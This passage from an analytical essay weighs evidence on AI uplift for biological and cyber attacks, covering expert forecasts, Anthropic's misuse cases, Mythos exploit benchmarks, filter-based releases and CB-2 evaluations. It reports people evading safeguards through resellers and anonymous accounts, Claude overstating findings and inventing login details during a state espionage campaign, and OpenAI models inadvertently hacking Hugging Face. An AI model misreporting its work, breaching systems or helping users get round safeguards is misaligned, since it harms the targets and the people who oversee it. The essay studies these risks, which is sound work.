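| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same influenza scenario, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers about the effect of AI. The safeguards in the last row are closed weights, protection against jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's refusals), and a legal requirement that companies that make DNA screen their customers and orders. Experts thought these safeguards together would remove most of the added risk. Only the screening is possible with an open-weight release.

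The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. A high score on a test is a much weaker sign of danger than half of all non-experts being able to make a live virus, yet the median estimate was slightly higher for the high test score. The difference may be noise, but it suggests that the experts didn't have a precise idea of how much greater ability would raise the risk of an attack.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey implies that experts should then have raised their estimate to about 1.5%. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists in connection with Active Site's trial, for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median was again 0.3%.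 These were not necessarily the same people, and the question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that people's answers to hypothetical questions predict what they will believe when the hypothetical comes true.

Estimates also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the 77 put the annual risk at 0.005% or less (at most one such outbreak in 20,000 years), and a quarter put it at 1% or more (at least one a century).

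Parry and colleagues then told the forecasters the trial's results. The virologists had overestimated the novices most. Their median forecast was that 30% of the internet group and 40% of the group with models would finish the core tasks. The median superforecaster had expected 8% and 16%, which was much closer to the results. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

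They were also asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without. Their median estimate rose to 0.7%, so a fivefold increase in novices' success rate only slightly more than doubled the estimated risk. They may have attributed about a third of the risk to novices, since multiplying that third by five and leaving the rest unchanged gives almost exactly 0.7%. The rest could come from experts, governments and laboratory accidents, which the survey also counted as human-caused.

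Forecasts like these show what informed people believe, how much they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. Researchers can check the short-term ones, and models did well on tests sooner, but helped less in a laboratory, than these forecasters expected. The yearly risk of a large epidemic is much harder to check. The chance of a decade without one is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%, so such a decade would only slightly favour the lower figure.

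Simpler surveys are even less informative. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that 70% of more than 100 national security experts thought AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. Experts could have agreed whether they thought the risk had risen by 10% or tenfold.

### Five cases from Anthropic's records

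Companies that host models can also look at what people do with them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries.

| Subject of the research | Help from Claude | Effect of the biological filters |
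|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity | Editing research documents | Blocked an earlier request for help with a grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks | Confined the work to two weaker models |
| How viruses in the smallpox family disable immune defences | Drafting a whole grant application in about an hour | None, because the application focused on weakening the virus |
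| Animal venoms, as a source of painkillers and other drugs | Building a catalogue and a design tool | Little, by design |
| Redesigning toxins, mostly described as work on treatments | Computer design and progress reports | Little, by design |

Some details looked suspicious. The chikungunya application described civilian researchers, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. The researcher in the toxin case told Claude to describe the toxins vaguely in progress reports. In every case, people got around the rules that bar users in certain countries, sometimes with anonymous accounts or resellers.

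None of this established an intention to cause harm, and Anthropic wrote that it did not assert one. Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, went beyond the evidence. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody could determine from these cases what connection, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. Armies study infectious diseases to protect their own troops, and a scientist in a blocked country may hide only to use the same tools as colleagues elsewhere. To judge the research's purpose, Koblentz would want to know what the researchers have published, who funds them and whether the country has an active weapons programme. Even the scientists' own beliefs might not settle the question. Anthropic points out that most researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological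 weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

The cases also can't be used to estimate the missing number of attackers, because Anthropic chose them for being notable. In a separate sweep of 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The five cases also involve working scientists, several with state support, whereas Greenblatt's estimate concerns amateurs. How many amateurs would attempt an attack is a separate question from whether AI could help expert teams create new weapons.

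The records also don't show what the scientists would have done without Claude. Anthropic judged that the bird flu researcher got mainly clerical help, but it based this on the conversations and its knowledge of the models and had no comparison group. Finishing an application in an hour instead of several weeks saves time, but the laboratory work may take just as long. Banning the accounts could have provided a rough experiment if Anthropic had been able to see how the work went afterwards. In the chikungunya case, however, the people running the reseller platform regained access within days. They had already programmed it to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude refused. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not say which model that was or whether it answered.

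A model's developer has no records of how people use the model on their own computers. Elsewhere in its report, Anthropic describes someone developing electronic warfare software who used Claude alongside a model on an internal network. Anthropic could find this person only because some of the work went through Claude. If stricter filters lead more people to use downloaded models, hosted services will record fewer suspicious cases even if the number of people doing such work stays the same.

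Anthropic took the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers evade its controls to do work with both peaceful and harmful uses, but not as evidence that Claude was making a biological attack imminent. This limited conclusion seems right. It supports checking who gets access to the most capable models, as Anthropic recommends, but it barely helps in choosing a row of the table based on Greenblatt's estimate.

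### Predictions that an attack would test

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Juelich et al., Belfer Center, October 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might lead to a first major attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions.

Casper described the reasoning in an interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026). A major event is a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The group expects the model involved to be either open-weight or a closed model with poor safeguards. An attack using a well-protected closed model would be evidence against this prediction.

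Investigators who examined the attackers' computers could often tell whether the attackers had used a downloaded model. Judging the safeguards on a closed model would be harder, because almost any model that had helped terrorists would look poorly protected afterwards. The prediction would be easier to test if someone rated the safeguards of the leading models now. Investigators would also have to decide how much help makes an attack "AI-enabled", since an attack by a group that asked a chatbot one trivial question probably shouldn't count.

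The prediction is about how an attack would happen, so it can't be tested until there is one. An attack that killed 60 people would provide little evidence about the chance of a pandemic that kills millions. But an investigation of the attack might show what the attackers already knew, what they had tried before, and which steps the model helped with. Greenblatt and the forecasters had to guess these things.

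## Claude Mythos and software attacks

Biological tests use harmless stand-ins, so someone always has to argue that the result would carry over to a real weapon. Software tests need much less of that argument. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to do something the owner hasn't allowed, such as taking over the computer it runs on. A tester can run an exploit written by the model against a copy of the real program, and if it works, that shows the model can write one.

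In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from AI that finds software flaws automatically to be low, because attackers already had good tools and defenders seemed likely to stay ahead. Two years later Anthropic kept a model off the market because it was so good at finding them.

### The evidence for restricting Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model had found zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's developers, in every major operating system and web browser. Zero-days make a good test because the model can't have memorised them from its training data. The researchers gave the model a program's source code and a short request to look for flaws, and it did nearly all the rest alone.

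Claude Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The search took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Kapoor and colleagues had cited fuzzers, which are tools of this kind, as a reason that models would add little. But Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit.

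The clearest comparison with an earlier model came from a test on the Firefox browser. The researchers asked models to write exploits for a set of flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, in a version of Firefox from before Mozilla fixed them. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in 250 attempts, while Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred. Anthropic's system card says that almost every Mythos Preview success relied on the same two flaws, and that the model could exploit four distinct flaws overall, compared with one for Opus 4.6. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a layer of protection that a real attacker would also have to get through.

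Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening to find a way to take over a system remotely, and had a complete, working exploit by the morning. This anecdote has no comparison group, but one seems less necessary here than in biology, where a novice has to carry out the model's advice by hand in a laboratory. In software, the model can do the work itself. The engineers contributed almost nothing except the request, and the previous model nearly always failed at writing exploits by itself.

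*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a longer test on a simulated company network the institute had built. A full takeover of the network requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. Anthropic's system card describes a separate outside test in which the model found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

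When Anthropic made its decision, it had few tests hard enough to measure Mythos Preview's hacking ability. The model solved every challenge in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, so its score could not show how much further its abilities went. Two harder public benchmarks appeared within weeks, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported the results. ExploitBench tests whether a model can write exploits for the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. ExploitGym covers a wider range of software, with some standard protections turned off.

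| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, known flaws reproduced | 67% | 83% |
| Firefox, working exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 in 250 attempts |
| Open-source programs, complete takeovers from about 7,000 starting points | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitBench, flaws that gave full control, out of 41 | 0 | 21 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved as intended, out of 898 | 15 | 157 |
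| Simulated company network, average steps completed out of 32 | 16 | 22 |

The gain is modest on CyberGym, where a model only has to trigger a flaw described to it, and very large on the tests that require a working exploit.

According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's safety policy did not require the company to restrict Mythos Preview. The decision on Mythos Preview rested on stronger evidence of capability than the one on Claude Opus 4, but outsiders could not compare that evidence with a limit Anthropic had published beforehand, as they could for Opus 4.

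### Epoch AI's review

Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence in June, and its conclusion about exploiting flaws differed from its conclusion about finding them.

To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two had looked equal partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on the older tests. The version also affected results at the UK's AI Security Institute, which first reported that Mythos Preview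 could not complete the institute's second simulated network, which represents industrial equipment. The institute later reported that the version Anthropic's partners received completed it in three of ten attempts.

The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Among 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise may reflect a much better model, but it may also reflect more searching, since Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and people who search harder find more flaws with any tool. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This doesn't show that the small models could have replaced Mythos Preview, because recognising a flaw in a passage that someone has already picked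 out is much easier than finding it in a whole program.

The best counterexample came from curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. The curl scan is close to a proper marginal test because it measures what the model adds after other AI tools have already been used, but it covers only one, unusually well-maintained program. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

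The choice of baseline affects the claim about finding flaws much more than the claim about exploiting them. Finding the FFmpeg flaw was a large advance over the fuzzers of 2024, but the gain in finding flaws over the models of early 2026 is uncertain. The gain in exploiting flaws is large against either baseline.

### Why a proven ability isn't a proven increase in risk

Defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them, so wide access to it can either increase or reduce the number of flaws exploited. In a hypothetical example, a widely used system has 100 serious flaws, and attackers exploit two of them in a year. Once everyone has a strong model, attackers can exploit 10% of the flaws that remain. If defenders have fixed 50 by then, attackers exploit five. If defenders have fixed 80, attackers exploit two, the same as before, and if they have fixed 90,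 attackers exploit one.

A test of the model can measure the change from 2% to 10%, but not the number of fixes, which depends on who gets the model first and how many people are available to check reports, write patches and install them. If only defenders have the model at first and they fix 50 flaws, attackers without it exploit one flaw in a year instead of two.

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, as they eventually did from fuzzers, but think attackers could gain more at first if AI companies release such models carelessly. This is a forecast, as was the 2024 verdict, which assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos to try to make that assumption true for a few months.

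### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave free use of Mythos Preview to large companies and foundations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

By 22 May, the partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Claude Mythos helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

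The figures for open-source software, where volunteers often do the repairs, show how slow repairs are. Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 projects.

| Stage, for flaws rated high or critical | Number by 22 May |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real, at any level of severity | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
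| Fixed | 75 |

At the same confirmation rate, about 3,900 of the flagged flaws would be serious, so the maintainers had fixed about 2% of them. Anthropic expected this to improve because maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and some fix flaws without announcing it. But it admitted that its reports were adding to an overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

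Companies that repaired their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. This fits Epoch AI's view that ordinary models were already good at finding flaws. It also suggests that many defenders needed people to make repairs more than they needed a better model.

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that almost none of the flaws had been fixed, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Slow volunteers and a long queue of checks seem enough to explain the low number. The complaint about trust is harder to answer, because Anthropic can't describe an unfixed flaw without helping attackers. As a partial solution, in April it had published hashes of some of its withheld reports. A hash is a short code computed from a document.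 Once a report is published, anyone can check that it matches its hash, which would show that Anthropic already had the report in April. Until then, readers can learn nothing about the report's contents from the hash.

Cheng and colleagues expected models of this level to be widely available within 6 to 12 months, which gave defenders little time. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 less than five months after the April announcement. Mythos Preview had solved about 17% of ExploitGym tasks, and GLM-5.3 had solved about 12% of a slightly smaller set.

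### Recorded attacks

Records of actual attacks should show whether any of this has led to harm. In November 2025, five months before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial firms and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions in each operation. Claude overstated its findings and sometimes invented login details, so its operators had to check its results.

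The campaign showed that people were already using AI to carry out real intrusions, not only to advise on them. But the 80 to 90% figure is AI's share of the labour and doesn't measure uplift. A state-backed group could have paid people to do the same tasks, and nobody knows how many of the successful break-ins would have happened without AI. The evidence of uplift is stronger for the number of attempts. If a few people can supervise attacks on 30 organisations, a shortage of skilled staff limits such a group much less than before, even if each attack is no more likely to succeed.

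The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and that OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner. The breach involved the company's live systems, which partly answers the objection that simulated networks are too easy. However, nobody was trying to rob or spy on Hugging Face, so the incident demonstrated a danger from the models' own behaviour but didn't measure how much they would help a criminal.

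Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. The signatories know a lot about the subject, but some have a financial interest in it because they sell AI models or security products. Their letter is a prediction and shouldn't count as a record of harm.

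Sceptics point out that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and no catastrophe followed. This counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence about Mythos Preview, which was clearly better at writing exploits. Sceptics also made this argument only a short time after the release. A spy who copies files quietly may go unnoticed for months, and investigators who find a break-in may have no way to tell whether a model wrote the code. Epoch AI concluded that if such abilities became widely available, people would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

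### Fable 5 and the June withdrawal

Anthropic wrote on 22 May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Claude Mythos. Eighteen days later it began selling one of these models, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5 but has different safeguards. In the web and phone apps, requests that Fable 5's filters flag as related to hacking go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has no such filters on cyber work, and only vetted partners could use it.

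Anthropic no longer disputed that the underlying model was dangerous, so the added risk from Fable 5 depended almost entirely on the filters. As long as they held, a hacker would get about as much help from Fable 5 as from Opus 4.8. A hacker who got past them would have Mythos 5, which completed 36.7% of the tasks on a test of multi-step attacks, compared with 16.6% for Opus 4.8. In the system card for the two models, Anthropic (2026) reported tests by its own staff and by outsiders, and concluded that breaking the cyber filters was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". It also said it had put broad coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner, which means the filters would catch more harmless work.

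On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw both models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the order as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export, even within the United States. A company that doesn't know its users' citizenship has almost no way to obey such a rule except to switch the model off. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls this a strained use of the law, partly because a model's future answers don't exist yet, and the department's own export bureau has said that potential access to them is not a release.

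Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but calls what the government has created "an arbitrary, post-hoc system without any rhyme or reason". The case for releasing Fable 5 relied on its filters, so the most relevant evidence for withdrawing it would have been a working bypass. An assessor would also need to know how much the bypass unlocked, how much skill it took and whether Anthropic could fix it. Some people suspected the administration had another motive, because it had been disputing military uses of Claude with Anthropic for almost a year. Outsiders could not rule out such a motive without evidence of a real weakness in the filters.

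The models became available again on 1 July. According to a notice on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations.

The government's procedure has since become more regular but no more open. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Conner (2026), in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions*, wrote in October that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it. The government may have good reasons to keep a particular bypass secret, but it is less clear why it would need to hide the standard itself. Unless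 the standard is published, developers can't tell in advance what evidence would satisfy the government, and outsiders can't check whether it treats companies alike.

The abilities that Anthropic restricted in April have since become ordinary. On the same test of multi-step attacks, Mythos Preview scored 29.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 67.6% with its safeguards removed, though this comparison holds only if the tasks are still comparable. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's models with fewer filters. Anthropic now relies more on filters and on checking who the customer is than on keeping its strongest models from the public.

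### Cryptographic weaknesses that nobody outside can examine

In July 2026, Anthropic published some of its early findings about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers using Mythos Preview had seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and found a better attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected systems in use, so Anthropic could explain both, and other specialists could check the work. For HAWK, they could do this by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme.

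More serious findings became public on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that American AI companies had discovered weaknesses in cryptography now in use. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. They did not name any algorithm or disclose their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

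People had to judge the danger from the wording of conflicting official statements. The NSA's own notice called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while the three agencies' statement found no immediate and widespread threat. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both can be true if an attack is possible but difficult, or if it matters mainly for secrets that must be kept for years. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the week's conflicting warnings rattled markets.

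There is some indirect evidence that the weaknesses are real. The Record reported in December that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Both companies also brought forward their own move to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. Moving sooner is expensive, so they presumably believe the weaknesses are real, but their decision doesn't show how severe the weaknesses are.

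Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, which may be the most informative detail. It is unclear from the statement whether these were the same weaknesses. If they were, a third laboratory could probably find them too, and secrecy will protect people only until it does. The remedy would be to replace the affected algorithms quickly, whichever company released such a model first.

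Organisations can start that work without knowing the details, since many already planned to adopt the new standards. But outsiders need the details to judge the companies' next releases. Both companies say they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, and outsiders can't assess those safeguards without knowing what they have to block. Secrecy about an ordinary software flaw usually ends once people have installed the fix, but here it may have to last until banks, governments and device makers have replaced the old algorithms, which could take years. The joint statement also lacks the kind of hashes that Anthropic published in April, so outsiders can't use it to check later what the companies knew in December.

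## Novel biological weapons: judging a harm that has never happened

Testers can run an exploit against a copy of the program it attacks, and other specialists can check a new attack on a cipher once they know the details. Nobody can safely test a new biological weapon, because making one would create the danger the test was meant to measure. For each of its most capable models, Anthropic still has to decide whether someone could use it to develop such a weapon, which is the danger its CB-2 threshold covers.

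### What a model must do to cross CB-2

Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is currently the main barrier to developing novel chemical or biological weapons. A well-resourced team could then use the model to design and deploy a weapon from start to finish, when it would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the policy's footnotes, the weapon must have the potential for consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse, and the team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from leading programmes. "A small number" means something like hundreds, and "otherwise" means with only the AI models of 2023.

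When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, CB-2 covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts, to make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic has since made the threshold easier to cross by reducing the required damage, but it has also replaced help with substitution, which makes the threshold harder to cross, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out.

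The change from help to substitution matters for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic assessed under the new wording in June. Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 but thought that, without safeguards, it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is close to what the old wording described.

The old wording was too broad, since it could cover any model that makes a weapons team more productive. But Anthropic thinks that for expert teams working on novel biological weapons, Mythos 5 can probably go beyond raising productivity and "materially increase their chances of success". Marginal risk depends on how much the model changes the chance of success, whether or not it replaces anyone. So a team that already has its world-leading specialist could gain a lot from a model below CB-2.

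### Why no trial can test it directly

A direct test would give some well-funded teams the model and others only the tools available in 2023, then count how many in each group produced a weapon that could kill millions. No one could justify running this test, because even a version that stopped after the laboratory work would leave a dangerous new agent in existence.

Active Site avoided this problem in its laboratory trial by using harmless procedures. It could do so because scientists know how people make existing viruses and which safe tasks resemble those steps. A novel weapon has no established method to imitate, so nobody can be sure that a stand-in task includes what would be the hardest parts of the real work.

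Anthropic therefore relies on written plans, harmless design problems and specialists' opinions. It acknowledges that it could not test in a laboratory whether Mythos 5's biological designs would work. Graders might overrate or underrate a plan's chance of success. Participants in the exercises usually have 16 hours, while the team in the definition could work for years.

### The evidence on the Mythos models

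In expert red-teaming, specialists develop an attack scenario with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). For Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it would see a meaningful sign of CB-2 ability if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave a 4. More than a dozen experts took part, and none gave a 4.

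Anthropic also ran a trial in which ten biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or defence had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Anthropic would have considered a single plan notable if graders judged it credible and greatly improved by the model, and if the results stood out from those of earlier models. No plan met that standard. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used five teams, each with a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan had critical gaps.

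The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might have reached CB-2 came from an exercise in protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered strain of a crop fungus. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a defence. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that producing such work without AI would have taken 72.5 working days on average.

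Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But every team used the model, so the exercise could not show how far behind the generalists would have been without it. Six teams is also a small sample. If all six had been equally good, generalists would still have taken the top two places one time in five by chance.

Two automated tasks came from Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to design gene therapies. In one, the model uses measurements of RNA sequences to predict how other sequences will score and to design better ones. Dyno had already given this task to 57 people from the top of the field's American job market. In the other, the model predicts which altered versions of a harmless virus's shell will assemble correctly. The data for both tasks are unpublished, so a model can't have memorised the answers. Mythos 5 did best of the models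 tested on the shell task, and its performance held up when Anthropic supplied misleading training data, which had hurt earlier models.

| Evidence | Mythos Preview (April) | Mythos 5 (June) | Mythos 5.1 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' ratings of uplift | Median 2 of 4; nobody gave 4 | Two biology experts put it at or above the level of a knowledgeable specialist | Biology median 2; two chemists put it at specialist level and one gave 0 |
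| Plans for a catastrophic attack | None both credible and greatly improved by the model | Critical gaps in all five | Plans by Anthropic's own science fellows only marginally feasible |
| Generalist and specialist teams, all using the model | No result | Two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams | Two specialist teams slightly ahead of three generalist teams |
| RNA task, compared with 57 people | Average in the top quarter | Average in the top quarter; one run beat the best human design | Average in the top quarter; one run beat the best human prediction |
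| Anthropic's verdict | Below CB-2 | Below CB-2, but "much less clear" | Below CB-2 |

Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below the threshold mainly because the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers found new and showed poor strategic judgement, for example by carrying out plans after detecting flaws in them. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic added that the model sometimes misreported what scientific papers had found and wrote laboratory plans that ignored limits on space and staff. These weaknesses matter more for a novel weapon than for a known one, because a team developing a novel weapon has no published method to fall back on. The verdicts seem right on the published evidence, though Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 might already be able to replace a world-class expert in a few areas.

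Anthropic also judged Mythos 5.2, released in November, to be below CB-2. The teams worked on new problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. Most participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, but no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the verdict but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it. He also doubted that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it mattered.

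### How much a few experts can rule out

Suppose that 12 experts rate a model and none gives it a 4, the top score. If they are typical of all such experts, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 22% of experts would give a 4. That is well below the one-third rule that Anthropic used for Mythos Preview. But only three chemistry experts are mentioned for Mythos 5.1, and with three the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 63%. The ratings for chemical weapons therefore don't rule out that most experts would have given a 4.

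The experts also used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic had trained not to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic suspects that some of the weaknesses were worse in this version, though it saw similar ones in the final model. This could make the final model look safer than it is, because the weaknesses are the main reason for placing it below CB-2. Anthropic says the problem modestly reduces its confidence in the verdict.

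The automated tasks may understate what a well-funded attacker could achieve. On the RNA task, people had up to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the small chunks of text that developers use to measure a model's work. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a million output tokens from the newer model cost $40, so a team with $1 million could buy 25,000 times as many. Most of the extra work would probably add little, but nobody has published how the scores change as the budget grows. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when Anthropic gave it more time, two million tokens and some earlier attempts to learn from.

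Question-and-answer benchmarks are easy to compare from one model to the next. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that these benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. But a multiple-choice virology test is weak evidence of whether a model can invent something new. The exercises that come closer to CB-2 are harder to compare. Graders estimated that Mythos 5 saved 72.5 working days and Mythos 5.2 saved 15, but the models worked on different problems, so the drop doesn't mean that the newer model is less useful.

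### Four years without an attack

No one is known to have used AI to cause a biological catastrophe in the four years since ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. If such attacks happened at a constant average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in four years would be e^(−4r), which falls to 5% when r is about 0.75. The absence of known attacks therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about three attacks every four years. Lowering that limit to one attack a century would take about 300 years without an attack.

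A constant rate is also the wrong assumption, because the models keep improving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rate was 0.01 in the first year and doubled every year after that. The chance of four years without an attack would be 86%, compared with 96% if the rate had stayed at 0.01. Four such years would be unsurprising in either case, but the chance of an attack in the fifth year would be about 15% with the doubling rate and 1% with the constant rate.

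A finding of low risk can go out of date quickly. *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts that a review by Peppin and colleagues found no immediate risk from language models in December 2024, and that by April 2025 OpenAI was warning that its models were approaching the level it calls High. The warning was the company's judgement, not a recorded harm, but the review had covered weaker models than those OpenAI was warning about.

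There is hardly any record for the strongest models. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and none of the biological cases involved a Fable or Mythos model. Fable 5 has been on general sale without interruption only since 1 July. Five months without an attack rule out only rates above about seven attacks a year, and this evidence covers only a model with filters.

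A lack of incidents is equally weak evidence about whether the filters are needed. According to The Next Web, the 133 million conversations that Anthropic ran with its biological filters off came from contractors. Few of these contractors, if any, would have wanted a weapon, so harm was unlikely with or without filters.

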